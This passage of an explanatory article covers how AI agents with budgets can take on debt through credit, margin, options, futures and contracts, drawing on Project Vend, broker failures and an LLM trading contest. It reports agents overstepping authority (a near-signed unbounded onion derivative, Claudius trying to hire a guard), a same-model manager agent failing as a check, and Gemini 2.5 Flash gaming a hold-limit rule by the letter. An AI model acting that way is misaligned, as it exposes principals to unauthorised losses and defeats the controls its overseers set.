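# How AI agents can owe more than their cash budgets: leverage, credit and contracts

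## What an agent can owe beyond the cash it holds

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a trading account, a cloud account or email, without a person approving each step. Some agents now handle money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as one that keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and carries out transactions on its own, needs no human approval for each transaction, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges, payment networks and other agents. The person or company an agent acts for, called its principal, normally owes whatever the agent commits to, within the limits of contract law.

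The simplest way to limit such an agent is to give it a fixed sum. The cash set aside for the agent at a given moment is its balance. An agent with a balance of $1,000 cannot pay out $1,001, but it may well be able to promise $5,000. It can order goods on credit, start a service that bills at the end of the month, borrow to buy shares, or agree to a contract whose cost depends on a future price. Its balance may not change when it takes on these obligations. If the cash later runs out, a creditor with recourse, meaning a right to collect from the principal's other assets, can demand the rest from the principal.

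### Outflows, commitments and contingent liabilities

The word "spending" can cover outflows, commitments and contingent liabilities, which need to be kept separate. An outflow is cash that leaves the balance, as when a shop agent pays for a crate of soda at the counter. A commitment is a promise that makes a later payment due, whether or not the agent pays anything now. The agent makes one when it orders a crate for next month, to be paid for on delivery. A contingent liability is a sum that falls due only if some event occurs, such as a price rise or a breach of contract. The agent takes one on when it guarantees a customer a refund if the soda is flat.

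US federal agencies have long kept the first two apart. What they call an "obligation" is, in the definition that Hobnob Blog's *From the Congressional Glossary* reproduces, a definite commitment that creates a legal liability to pay, immediately or in the future. An agency incurs one when it places an order or signs a contract. The payment that later settles it is an "outlay", which GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005), from the US Government Accountability Office, defines as the issuing of checks, cash or electronic transfers to liquidate an obligation. (Federal usage has a trap in it: for GAO, a "commitment" is only an administrative reservation of funds ahead of an obligation, which is an earlier and weaker thing than a promise to a supplier.)

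Contingent liabilities fit this scheme badly because, according to GAO, federal budget authority normally does not cover them in advance. Loan guarantees are the main exception, because for most programs Congress must now appropriate the expected subsidy cost before an agency can commit to a guarantee.

### The exposure formula

A balance is a stock of cash, and a bank can read it off at any instant. Exposure is the most the principal could end up paying because of what the agent has done so far. It is a ceiling on claims, many of which have not arrived yet. A working formula is

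exposure = cash already paid + bills incurred but unpaid + firm promises not yet due + the worst case of contingent liabilities − whatever the principal can cancel free of charge

Suppose a shop agent starts with $1,000 and spends $300 on stock. It has also received $250 of snacks that it hasn't paid for. For next month, it has ordered $600 of printed shirts, which it can't return, and it has ordered $200 of shelving, which it can cancel without charge until Friday. Its exposure is the $300 it spent, plus the $250 it owes for snacks, plus the $800 it has ordered, minus the $200 it can still cancel, or $1,150. That is more than the $1,000 it started with, even though it still has $700 in the bank. If the agent doesn't cancel the shelving in time, its exposure rises to $1,350 on Saturday.

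Someone has to come up with the $1,350 up front, but this exposure is not the same as a loss. The principal will have snacks, shirts and shelving to show for the money, and may sell the shirts at a profit.

A limit on the size of each purchase does not limit the total an agent can spend. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a permission scheme for trading agents that limits the value of each order and separately limits gross exposure (all positions added together), net exposure (after opposite positions offset each other), the day's loss and the number of orders in a period.

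The total also has to include what every agent deployed by the same principal could owe. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per order, whose principal would tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. When a price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the fleet exceeded the shared limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. The simulated agents were simple random processes with a burst built in, so the result is little evidence of how often real fleets would act together. It does show that checking each order separately doesn't keep the fleet's total exposure within the principal's limit.

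### Why the last two terms are hard to measure

A company's ordinary accounts supply some of the formula. Many companies outside the United States follow the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*. It calls money owed for goods or services received "trade payables" if they have been invoiced and "accruals" if they have not. Accruals include pay due to employees. Both are liabilities, and together they make up the bills incurred but unpaid.

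Firm promises are already harder to find, because the standard leaves out contracts that neither side has begun to perform, unless a contract's unavoidable cost exceeds its expected benefit. So the $600 shirt order would not normally appear as a liability until the printer delivered the shirts.

Contingent liabilities do not appear on the balance sheet. A company discloses them in the notes to its accounts unless the chance of paying is remote. A possible obligation goes on the balance sheet only if the company will more likely than not have to pay. An accountant may therefore recognise nothing for a 40 percent chance of owing $10,000, while the exposure formula counts the full $10,000 because it measures the worst case. Accounts aim to give a fair picture of the company, so a principal cannot find the worst case in them.

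Even with good data, the principal has to choose which loss figure to budget by. In Mohammadi's simulation, when a purchase goes wrong, the principal recovers three quarters of its value on average. On a $15,000 order, which is about the median, the average loss is therefore $3,750. The 95th-percentile loss, which the proposed system charges against the budget, is $7,800, and the worst case is $15,000. A principal who budgets $7,800 per order instead of $15,000 can place roughly twice as many orders, but will sometimes lose more than the budgeted amount.

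Some contingent liabilities have no maximum. The amount owed may depend on a market price, which can rise without limit, or on how long something continues when nobody has agreed an end date. A cautious estimate can still put a number on a likely bad case, but that number is a judgement about probability, and the actual debt could be larger.

For a single order, it is often easy to work out how much the principal can cancel free of charge. Cancellation clauses normally limit the maximum liability under a contract, as Hobnob Blog notes. But the right to cancel can lapse, as it did with the shelving, and it helps only if someone knows that the contract exists and acts in time. The loss that remains after all refunds and recoveries also differs greatly between a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract. Mohammadi would not let the agent itself declare which kind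 a transaction is, because a compromised agent could label a final payment as refundable.

### The onion contract

A small episode from 2025 illustrates nearly all of this. In Project Vend, the AI developer Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes the second phase, by which time the shopkeeper agent, "Claudius", had a manager agent named "Seymour Cash". Both ran on Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced with newer versions.

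A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would make a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Neither Claudius nor Seymour Cash, the other agent, objected. Seymour Cash found wholesale prices from $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, chose $0.65 as a middle estimate and drafted terms for 400 pounds. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was then above $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

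By then it was no longer a purchase of onions. The shop would never own any. It was taking one side of a bet on the price, and for any January price *p* above $0.65 it would owe

400 × (*p* − 0.65) dollars

At $0.80, the top of the range that Seymour Cash had found, that is $60. At $2.00 it is $540, and at $5.00 it is $1,740. There is no price at which the formula stops. In the other direction there is a limit, because onions cannot cost less than nothing, so the most the shop could ever collect was $260. Signing would have cost nothing. On that day the cash paid, the unpaid bills and the firm promises would all have been zero, and the whole exposure would have sat in the contingent term, without a maximum. (Traders would call this a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else.)

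It would have been safer for the shop to buy 400 pounds at $0.65 and store them for the engineer. That would have taken $260 out of its balance immediately, but a later jump in the price would have cost it nothing. A check on payments would have flagged this purchase but missed the bet the shop made instead.

Project Vend had such a check. Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no payment interface, so that it would always go to a human before buying anything. That is a sound control on payments, but agreeing to the onion contract took only a chat message. Seymour Cash was nominally a second check, having announced that all financial decisions needed its approval, but it had drafted this deal itself. Anthropic observed that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both were the same underlying model, and that it granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight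 times as often as it refused them.

The contract fell through largely by luck. Another employee saw the exchange and told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts for onions, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. The law would not have applied to potatoes. The sums were small, and Anthropic's staff were deliberately trying to trip the agents up, so the episode doesn't show how often an agent would agree to such a contract unprompted. But the stakes were low only because the quantity was small. On the same terms, a contract for 400,000 pounds would have cost $540,000 at a market price of $2.00 a pound.

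Claudius made other promises without spending cash. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to recruit an employee as a security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. The manager agent cut discounts but doubled the number of store credits, each of which commits the store to supplying goods later.

### Bankruptcy at zero

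The first version of the shop had a simpler rule. The instructions to Claudius, partly reproduced in Anthropic's June 2025 report on that phase, gave it a starting balance and the warning "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". They also included advice against orders much larger than the machine and the storeroom could hold.

The rule does limit outflows where an agent can only pay up front, because the agent can't spend more than its balance. The steepest fall in the first shop's value came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss, but the shop could lose no more on the cubes than it had paid for them. The same pattern appears in the newest test of this kind, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, in which current models ran fifteen real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports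 that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for 77 hours. All fifteen lost money, but the losses ranged from $18 to $503, so none exceeded the starting cash.

The zero-balance rule takes effect too late when an agent's debt comes from a promise. An agent with $400 that had signed the onion contract would have been in good standing all autumn. At $2.00 a pound, it would go bankrupt in January, when it paid the $540 it owed, months after signing. If it did not pay, its balance would never fall below zero, so it would not be bankrupt under the rule as written.

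The rule also leaves out what happens after the agent's balance reaches zero. Bankruptcy ends the game in the experiment, but real creditors with recourse can turn to the principal. Andon Labs is the principal at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that it handed to an agent named Luna with $100,000 to spend. The company had signed the three-year lease itself, at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. Luna then hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported, so the company owes their wages even if Luna's budget runs out.

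The main ways an agent can end up owing more than its cash balance differ in how much cash it pays on the first day and in what, if anything, stops the debt from growing.

| Route | Paid today | What can fall due later | What sets the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought with a broker's loan | Part of the price | The loan and interest, even if the shares become worthless | The size of the loan, plus interest |
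| Short sales and some derivatives | A security deposit | The loss if the price moves the wrong way | Often nothing, because a price has no ceiling |
| Cloud services billed after use | Often nothing | The bill for everything used | How much the agent uses before someone or something stops it |
| Cards and subscriptions | The first charge, or nothing during a free trial | Renewals, and charges that arrive after approval | The length of the term and the right to cancel |
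| Signed contracts and orders on supplier credit | Nothing, or a deposit | The invoice, or damages if the principal backs out | The contract price, plus damages unless a clause caps them |

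## Margin loans, short sales and derivatives

An agent with $10,000 in a trading account can hold $20,000 of shares if a broker lends it the other $10,000, or a much larger amount of oil or currency through a derivative. Holding a position larger than the cash put down for it is called leverage. Gains and losses depend on the size of the whole position, so a large enough price move against it uses up the deposit and leaves the principal in debt to the broker.

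Brokers guard against this by requiring margin (cash or securities held as collateral) and by liquidating, or forcibly closing, the position when the margin runs short. A customer loses at most the deposit as long as the broker can close every position in time, but can end up owing the broker money if it can't.

### Buying shares with a margin loan

Suppose an agent deposits $10,000, borrows $10,000 from the broker and buys $20,000 of shares. The principal's equity is the value of the shares minus the loan. The Federal Reserve's Regulation T requires the customer to put up half the price at the time of purchase (the initial margin), according to CertFuel's *Margin Requirements*, a study guide for brokers' exams. After that, FINRA, which writes the rules for US brokers, requires equity of at least 25 percent of the shares' current value (the maintenance margin). Brokers may require more.

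If the shares are worth *V*, the loan is *L* and the maintenance rate is *m*, the broker calls for more margin when the equity *V* − *L* drops below *mV*. That happens when the shares are worth less than

*L* / (1 − *m*)

With a $10,000 loan and a maintenance requirement of 25 percent, the broker issues a margin call when the shares fall to $13,333, a loss of a third of their value. The principal can then add cash, or the broker can sell shares. If the shares are worth $13,000, the equity is $3,000 and the requirement is $3,250, so $250 of new cash is enough. Without new cash, the broker has to sell $1,000 of shares, four times the shortfall, to bring the equity back to 25 percent of the remaining shares' value.

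The shares can fall another 25 percent from $13,333 before they are worth less than the loan. The fall from *L* / (1 − *m*) to *L* is always the fraction *m*, so the maintenance rate is also the largest further drop between the call and the sale that still lets the broker recover the full loan.

Now suppose the company announces terrible news in the evening, and the shares open the next morning worth $8,000, down from $20,000. Their value never passed through $13,333 while the market was open, so the broker had no chance to act on the way down. It sells everything for $8,000 and keeps the money, and the principal still owes $2,000. Including the deposit, the principal has lost $12,000 on a $10,000 balance.

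If the shares had become worthless, the debt would have been $10,000 plus interest. The principal's exposure on the day of purchase was therefore $20,000 plus interest, about twice the agent's balance. That is a large amount, but it is the most the principal could lose, and anyone can calculate it before the agent trades.

### The US margin rules since June 2026

Under FINRA's margin rule, Rule 4210, brokers used to count how often each customer bought and sold on the same day. They classed customers who did so frequently as "pattern day traders" and required them to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. FINRA (2026) abolished the count and the $25,000 minimum from June 4, 2026, though brokers that need longer have until October 20, 2027 to switch. The regular maintenance requirements have not changed.

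Instead of applying the old test, brokers must calculate an "intraday margin deficit" for each day a customer makes a trade that uses up margin. This is roughly the largest amount by which the account fell short of its required margin after such a trade. If a broker can't tell which of two trades came first, it must assume the order that gives the larger deficit.

The change lets much smaller accounts trade frequently on margin, including accounts of a few thousand dollars that an agent might run. Brokers may monitor accounts in real time and block orders that would take them below their required margin, but they don't have to, and FINRA also permits a single calculation per day. If an account has a deficit, the broker must have the customer cover it "as promptly as possible". A customer who makes a practice of paying late, and leaves a deficit uncovered for five business days, faces a freeze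 of up to 90 days on new borrowing and new short positions. Deficits of no more than $1,000 or 5 percent of the account's equity, whichever is smaller, do not count towards that practice.

A program can place hundreds of orders before the close. If its broker calculates margin requirements once a day, the program could build a position too large for its margin and lose money on it before the broker noticed. A principal who relies on the broker's margin check should find out whether it runs before each order or only afterwards.

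### Short sales

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and must later buy the same number to give back. The seller profits if the price falls and loses if it rises.

Suppose an agent deposits $10,000 and sells short 200 shares at $100. The sale brings in $20,000, so the account now contains $30,000 in cash and a debt of 200 shares. At a share price of *p*, the principal's equity is

30,000 − 200*p* dollars

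FINRA's minimum for short positions is 30 percent of the shares' current value. CertFuel's *Maintenance Margin Requirements* finds the share value that triggers a margin call by dividing the cash in the account by 1.30. In this example, that value is $23,077, or $115.38 a share. A rise of about 15 percent therefore triggers a call, whereas the buyer with a margin loan would face one only after a fall of a third. At $150 a share, the equity is zero. At $250, buying the shares back costs $50,000, so the principal loses the whole deposit and owes another $20,000.

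A short position also grows as it loses money, because the agent owes shares that have become more expensive. If it has borrowed 200 shares, a 10 percent rise costs it $2,000 when they are at $100 and $5,000 when they are at $250. Shares bought with a loan, by contrast, have less value left to lose as they fall. A short seller's loss has no maximum because share prices have no upper limit.

### Selling options

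An option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a certain date. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. The buyer pays the seller a fee, called the premium. The seller keeps the premium and must make the trade if the buyer exercises the option. A standard US share option covers 100 shares.

Suppose an agent sells one call with a strike price of $110 for a premium of $2 a share. It collects $200. If the shares end above $110, at a price of *p*, the result is a loss of

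100 × (*p* − 110) − 200 dollars

The agent breaks even at a share price of $112, and loses $3,800 at $150 and $13,800 at $250. The call is much like the onion contract, except that the agent's cash goes up by $200 on the day of the sale. Traders describe such a call as "uncovered" or "naked" when the seller does not own the shares.

The agent can cap its loss in simple ways. If it already owns 100 shares, it can deliver those, and a rise in the price costs it only the profit it might have made. Or it can buy a second call with a strike price of $120 for, say, $1 a share. Above $120, it gains a dollar on the second call for every dollar it loses on the first, so the most it can lose is the $1,000 difference between the two strike prices minus the $100 of premium it kept, or $900. Traders call this pair a credit spread.

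Some brokers set aside enough to cover the worst case from the start. Robinhood, a US retail broker, says on its help page *Options collateral* that it reserves the 100 shares behind a covered call, the full purchase price behind a cash-covered put, and the theoretical maximum loss on a credit spread. It does this while the order is still pending. Reserving collateral turns a contingent liability into a deduction from the balance, which is what a principal with a fixed budget would want. But the loss on a spread is capped only while the agent holds both options. If it sells the $120 call to raise cash, it has an uncovered call again.

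Brokers can't reserve the maximum loss on uncovered options, because there is no maximum, so they ask for enough margin to cover a likely price move against the customer. In its *Interpretations of Rule 4210*, FINRA suggests that brokers consider requiring more equity than the rule's minimum from customers with uncovered options, because of the risks of these positions.

### Futures and perpetual futures

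A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date. Neither side pays that price at the start, but both post margin. The exchange's clearinghouse stands between buyers and sellers, and each day it collects that day's losses from one side and passes them to the other.

If an agent buys a futures contract for 1,000 barrels of oil at $60 a barrel and posts $6,000 in margin, it controls $60,000 of oil. If the price falls by $10 a barrel, the contract loses $10,000, so the principal loses the margin and owes another $4,000. Interactive Brokers warns customers on its website that losses on futures may exceed the initial investment. The seller of a futures contract has no maximum loss. The buyer's maximum loss in this example seems to be $60,000, since one would expect the price of oil not to fall below zero.

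Crypto exchanges offer a variant called a perpetual future, which has no end date. Buyers and sellers make regular "funding" payments to each other, which keep the contract's price close to the coin's price. Leverage is often high. With $1,000 at 20 times leverage, an agent holds a $20,000 position, and the margin formula works as if it had borrowed the other $19,000. At a maintenance rate of 1 percent, the exchange liquidates the position when it is worth $19,192, after a fall of only 4 percent. If the price drops 10 percent before the exchange can act, the loss is $2,000, twice the margin.

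A margin setting determines how much of the agent's other money is at risk. Under isolated margin, the exchange counts only the cash assigned to that position as collateral, here $1,000. Under cross margin, it counts everything in the account. Suppose the account holds $10,000 in total. With isolated margin, the exchange closes the position after a 4 percent fall, and the other $9,000 is untouched. With cross margin, the position stays open until the price has fallen by almost half, but by then nearly all of the $10,000 is gone. Positions under cross margin also share the same cash, so a loss on one can force the exchange to close the others.

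Isolated margin suits a budget better, provided the agent can't change the setting or keep moving cash into a losing position. Even then, a price jump can cause a loss larger than the assigned cash. Many large crypto exchanges pay the excess from an insurance fund and, if the fund runs out, forcibly close the positions of traders on the winning side. This usually limits a customer's loss to the assigned cash, but this protection depends on the exchange's terms, much as negative balance protection does at ordinary brokers.

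### Which losses have a ceiling

| Position | Most the principal can lose |
|---|---|
| Shares bought with cash | The price paid |
| Shares bought with a margin loan | The deposit, the loan and the interest |
| A bought option, sold or left to lapse | The premium |
| A sold put | The strike price of the shares, minus the premium |
| A call sold against shares already owned | The price paid for the shares, minus the premium |
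| A credit spread | The gap between the strike prices, minus the net premium, while both options are open |
| A bought futures contract | The full contract price, and more if the price can go below zero |
| A short sale, an uncovered call or a sold futures contract | No maximum |
| A perpetual future with isolated margin | The assigned cash, if the exchange absorbs any excess |
| A perpetual future with cross margin | The whole account, if the exchange absorbs any excess |

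A position with a capped loss can still lose more than an agent's budget. An agent that sells a put on 100 shares with a strike price of $300 can lose nearly $30,000, so an agent with $1,000 shouldn't sell one. But because the maximum loss is known, a principal can compare it with the budget before the agent trades.

### A $200 option that becomes a $30,000 purchase

The difficulty with buying an option comes on the day it expires. Buying one otherwise looks like the safest way to use leverage, because the buyer pays the premium and can let the option lapse.

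Suppose an agent with $500 pays $200 for a call on 100 shares with a strike price of $300. The agent does not sell the option before it expires on Friday afternoon, when the shares are at $301 and the option is worth $100. The Options Clearing Corporation, the clearinghouse for US listed options, by default exercises any option that expires at least one cent in the money, unless the broker tells it not to. The agent's account therefore buys 100 shares for $30,000. If the shares open at $270 on Monday, the broker sells them for $27,000. After taking the agent's last $300, the broker can claim the remaining $2,700 from the principal.

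A bought put can leave the principal worse off. If the account doesn't own the shares, exercising the put sells them short, and on Monday the principal has a position with no maximum loss.

Most brokers try to prevent this by checking on the last afternoon whether the account could pay for the shares. If it could not, they sell the option or instruct the clearinghouse to let it lapse. They generally reserve the right to do this but do not promise to. FINRA's margin rules also let a customer exercise a profitable option and sell the resulting shares at the same time without meeting the margin requirement. Under the 2026 amendments, a broker may treat an exercise and a sale on the same day as simultaneous. Neither provision helps if the shares cannot be sold over a weekend.

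In the exposure formula, the option works like the shelving order that the shop agent could cancel until Friday. Until the deadline, the principal can get out by selling the option or giving an instruction not to exercise it, so the exposure is $200. After the deadline, it is $30,200. A spending control that records the option as a $200 purchase therefore understates the exposure by a factor of 151 once the deadline passes, although the record is correct for most of the option's life. The simplest remedy is to make the agent close every option at least a day before it expires.

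### Why liquidation fails when prices jump

To liquidate a position, a broker has to value the account at a current price, see that the margin is too low, send an order to close the position, and find someone who will trade near that price. If any of these steps goes wrong, the customer can lose more than the deposit. The last step fails when the price gaps overnight, because no one is trading. It also fails when many accounts hold the same losing position, because the forced sales push the price further against all of them.

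An agent's own stop-loss order has the same weakness. It tells the broker to sell once the price falls to a certain level, but the sale happens at the next available price. A stop-loss order at $13,333 would not have helped the agent whose shares opened at $8,000.

Brokers also liquidate accounts to protect themselves. *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order from the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), notes that Interactive Brokers generally liquidates accounts automatically and in real time when they run short of margin, "although it is not obligated to do so". The order concerns a day when the automatic system did not start. That day is one of three well-documented episodes in which customers ended up owing more than they had deposited. Liquidation failed for a different reason in each episode, and none involved an AI agent.

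### The Swiss franc in January 2015

From September 2011 the Swiss National Bank held the exchange rate at 1.20 francs to the euro. Betting that the franc would fall became popular, and Fortune (2015) reported that traders considered it safe. At about 4:30 a.m. New York time on January 15, 2015, the bank gave up the fixed rate.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2016) describes what followed at FXCM, then the largest US online currency broker for retail customers. Within seconds a euro was worth only 1.1659 francs. The fall triggered FXCM's "seatbelts", software that halted trading or suppressed prices when they looked abnormal. FXCM had designed the software for faulty prices, but this price was real. For nearly 45 minutes, clients could neither get quotes nor close their positions. By the time FXCM had reset the software,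 the euro had fallen as low as 1.0120 francs.

Suppose an account with 10,000 francs held euros worth 200,000 francs, which is 20 times leverage. At 1.1659 francs per euro, the account had lost 5,683 francs, and its owner would have kept more than 4,000 if anyone had been able to close the position at that price. After the delay, at 1.0120, the account had lost 31,333 francs and its owner owed 21,333.

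In March 2015, FXCM (2015) stated that its clients together owed it about $276 million, up from a first estimate of $225 million. That was about a fifth of the customer money it had held two weeks before the losses. FXCM was required to have only about $25 million in capital, so its clients' debts left it insolvent until it borrowed $300 million from the investment company Leucadia the next day. Fortune reported that Interactive Brokers lost $120 million in the same event.

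FXCM's account documents had promised to cancel clients' negative balances. US regulations forbid currency brokers to promise customers protection from losses, so the CFTC charged FXCM, which later settled (Finance Magnates, *FXCM Settles Another Regulatory Headache in US Ahead of Departure*). Two weeks after the crash, FXCM forgave the debts of about 90 percent of the affected clients (Golovtchenko, 2015, *FXCM Inc to Forgive 90% of Negative Client Balances*). It asked the other 10 percent, who were institutions, wealthy individuals and experienced traders, to pay. According to FXCM's statement, which LeapRate published, this group owed over 60 percent of the total debt. That is more than $165 million of the $276 million total. A company that trades through an AI agent would have more in common with the clients FXCM billed than with those whose debts it forgave.

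### OptionSellers.com in November 2018

The nearest precedent for an AI agent with a trading account may be a human manager with full discretion over other people's accounts, such as OptionSellers.com. Its clients' accounts were at INTL FCStone (now StoneX), the broker that processed the trades and held the margin.

OptionSellers had sold large numbers of uncovered options on natural gas and crude oil, according to *OptionSellers Investors, Left With Massive Losses Betrayed By INTL FCStone*, a statement from Chapman, Albin, lawyers for some of the clients. In mid-November 2018, the price of natural gas moved sharply. StoneX told its shareholders that about 300 client accounts fell below their required margin within the week, and the firm liquidated every position in them. The lawyers say their clients lost their entire investments in a single day.

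Liquidation did take place here, but too late to prevent debts. An uncovered option can cost its seller little for months while the underlying price stays well away from the strike price, but losses can then mount very quickly. Once the price passes the strike, they grow with every further move. The broker has to buy the option back to close the position, and this becomes expensive because other traders now fear the same move.

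At the end of 2018, the clients still owed StoneX $30.0 million, an average of about $100,000 per account. No account owed as much as $1.4 million. The client agreements made account holders liable for all losses and required them to reimburse the broker for any deficit, even though OptionSellers had chosen the trades. Clients brought arbitration claims against StoneX over their losses, and StoneX pursued clients for the money they owed.

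Disputes like these can last for years. StoneX's *Commitments and Contingencies*, from its accounts for the year to September 2025, lists $9.2 million that holders of liquidated accounts still owed, though it doesn't name OptionSellers. Every arbitration panel that decided one of those cases during the year awarded StoneX the full unpaid balance. Some other clients settled for all or part of what they owed.

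### Negative oil prices in April 2020

On April 20, 2020, the price of US crude oil for delivery in May settled at minus $37.63 a barrel, which meant sellers were paying buyers to take the oil. This broke the assumption that the buyer of a futures contract can lose no more than its full price.

The exchange group CME had published notices from April 3 that prices could go negative. The CFTC found that Interactive Brokers had begun to adapt its software but had not finished. Its data system rejected negative prices as errors, so customers couldn't see them or enter sell orders once the price was below zero. The system that valued accounts didn't receive the negative prices either, so it overstated what the accounts were worth, and automatic liquidation never started.

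A second fault let customers take larger positions. The broker's normal margin for one of the contracts was $8,462.50 that day, but its software required only the lower of that sum and the contract's full value. This made sense on the assumption that a buyer could never lose more than the full value, but it meant that the margin fell toward zero with the price. At $2.50 a barrel, a contract for 1,000 barrels required $2,500 of margin, so a customer with $8,462.50 could buy three contracts instead of one. Each contract then lost $40,130 by settlement, for a total loss of $120,390.

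Interactive Brokers (2020) announced the next day that customers had lost more than the equity in their accounts. It had paid the clearinghouses on their behalf and expected to lose about $88 million. It later raised that estimate to about $104 million, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers’ Loss From Oil Collapse Swelled to $104 Million*. The broker eventually compensated 272 customers for more than $82.57 million of losses, partly by forgiving what they owed, and paid a $1.75 million penalty.

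The compensation covered only the part of the loss caused by the price falling below zero, which in the example is $37,630 of the $40,130 lost on each contract. It went to customers who had held their contracts until settlement and had been logged in at some point between 2:08 and 2:30 p.m., while prices were negative. The regulator had a case because the broker's software was at fault. A customer who held on too long with a broker whose software worked would ordinarily have owed the full amount.

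## AI models trading with leverage, and the limits brokers set for them

In October 2025, the AI lab Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade crypto perpetual futures without human approval. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. The contest, called Alpha Arena, ran until November 3, and Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes its rules and early findings. Newer models have long since superseded all six, so the results show how models behaved in late 2025 but are a poor guide to how well current ones trade.

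Every two to three minutes, each model received recent prices, some technical indicators and the state of its own account. It got no news and no record of its earlier decisions beyond the positions it still held. It could bet on a rise or a fall in any of six coins on the exchange Hyperliquid, keep a position, or close it. To open a position, it had to state the quantity, the leverage, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the prices at which it would take its profit or cut its loss. Nof1 let the model decide the size of each position.

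### A $12,000 account with $91,000 of coins

Claude's positions grew much faster than its account balance. On the morning of October 19, the account was worth $10,259, and Claude held $12,387 of the coin XRP at 8 times leverage. It then bought 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, a position of about $67,000. By the early hours of the next day, it had also bought some ether, and prices had risen. The three positions were now worth $91,219 in total, 7.4 times the account's value of $12,296. A customer who buys US shares with a margin loan can start with a position worth at most 2 times their own money.

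Claude's bitcoin trade earned about $1,840 from a 2.8 percent rise in bitcoin's price. That profit was 18 percent of the account's value when Claude bought. Claude had set a profit target of $111,000 a coin and kept the position open through 443 consecutive decisions, until the price reached the target and the position closed automatically.

Claude estimated the risk of this trade at $997, roughly what it would have lost at its stop-loss price of $106,361. But a stop-loss order sells at the next available price, so the loss could have exceeded $997. If the stop had failed, the exchange would have liquidated the position at $103,972, less than 4 percent below the purchase price, for a loss of about $2,500.

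The liquidation prices in the snapshot are consistent with isolated margin. A crash that liquidated all three positions would therefore have left the account with the $4,305 not assigned to any of them, as long as Hyperliquid closed them in time or absorbed the excess loss. That is about 65 percent less than the $12,296 in the account at the time. Claude lost money more slowly, but its account was down to $5,799 when the contest ended two weeks later.

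### Final balances

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the results that Nof1's founder published:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost $17,702 of their $60,000, but none finished below zero, so none ended in debt. Alpha Arena is evidence that models will take positions several times their balance when allowed to.

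Qwen3-Max won the contest and bet the most heavily. Nof1 found that, given the same prompt, it often took positions several times as large as those of GPT-5 and Gemini. At one point, according to the crypto news outlet Blockworks, its only position was $42,720 of ether at 20 times leverage. A 5 percent fall in ether's price would have used up the margin behind that position.

One run per model over 17 days can't separate skill from luck at this leverage, because two or three trades can decide the ranking. Nof1 acknowledged this and reported that the rankings varied from run to run. The six results also weren't independent. In the Blockworks snapshot, every model was betting on rising prices, with leverage between 8 and 20 times. A principal who split money among all six so that their mistakes would differ would have held, in effect, one large bet on crypto. Mohammadi's simulated purchasing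 agents were designed to act together, but these were real models from different companies, and they still took the same side of the market.

The contest is better evidence about the models' trading habits. Some of these, such as Qwen's large positions and Claude's reluctance to bet on falling prices, also appeared in Nof1's trial runs before the launch. Nof1 later ran a season 1.5, in which eight models traded US stocks, again with $10,000 each.

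### How much of the leverage came from the prompt

Nof1's design choices partly explain the size of the bets. In early trials, the models traded too often and took tiny profits that the fees wiped out. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage, encouraging fewer but larger positions, and tying the size of a position to the model's stated confidence. It also wanted leverage because it produces results faster and tests a model's risk management harder. Each model's only goal was to maximize profit, so the contest can't show whether a model would borrow if its principal had only asked it to look after $10,000.

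Tying position size to a model's reported confidence looks like a mistake in hindsight. Qwen3-Max routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 found no apparent connection between these scores and how well the models traded. Under such a rule, an overconfident model follows its instructions by taking on more leverage.

Small changes in wording also mattered. An early prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, although the two amounts can be quite different in a leveraged account. The models sometimes guessed correctly and sometimes hesitated. Another prompt listed prices from newest to oldest and included an explicit note about the order, but several models still read the list the other way round, which makes a falling price look like a rising one.

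The trial most relevant to spending limits used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nof1 did not allow more than three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. The model then issued a new trading plan with a bland justification and went back to holding, which complied with the rule as written but defeated its purpose. Little was at stake, but a model under pressure to make a profit could get around a loosely worded borrowing limit in the same way. A broker can enforce the limit by refusing the order, regardless of how the model interprets its instructions.

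### Agents at ordinary brokers

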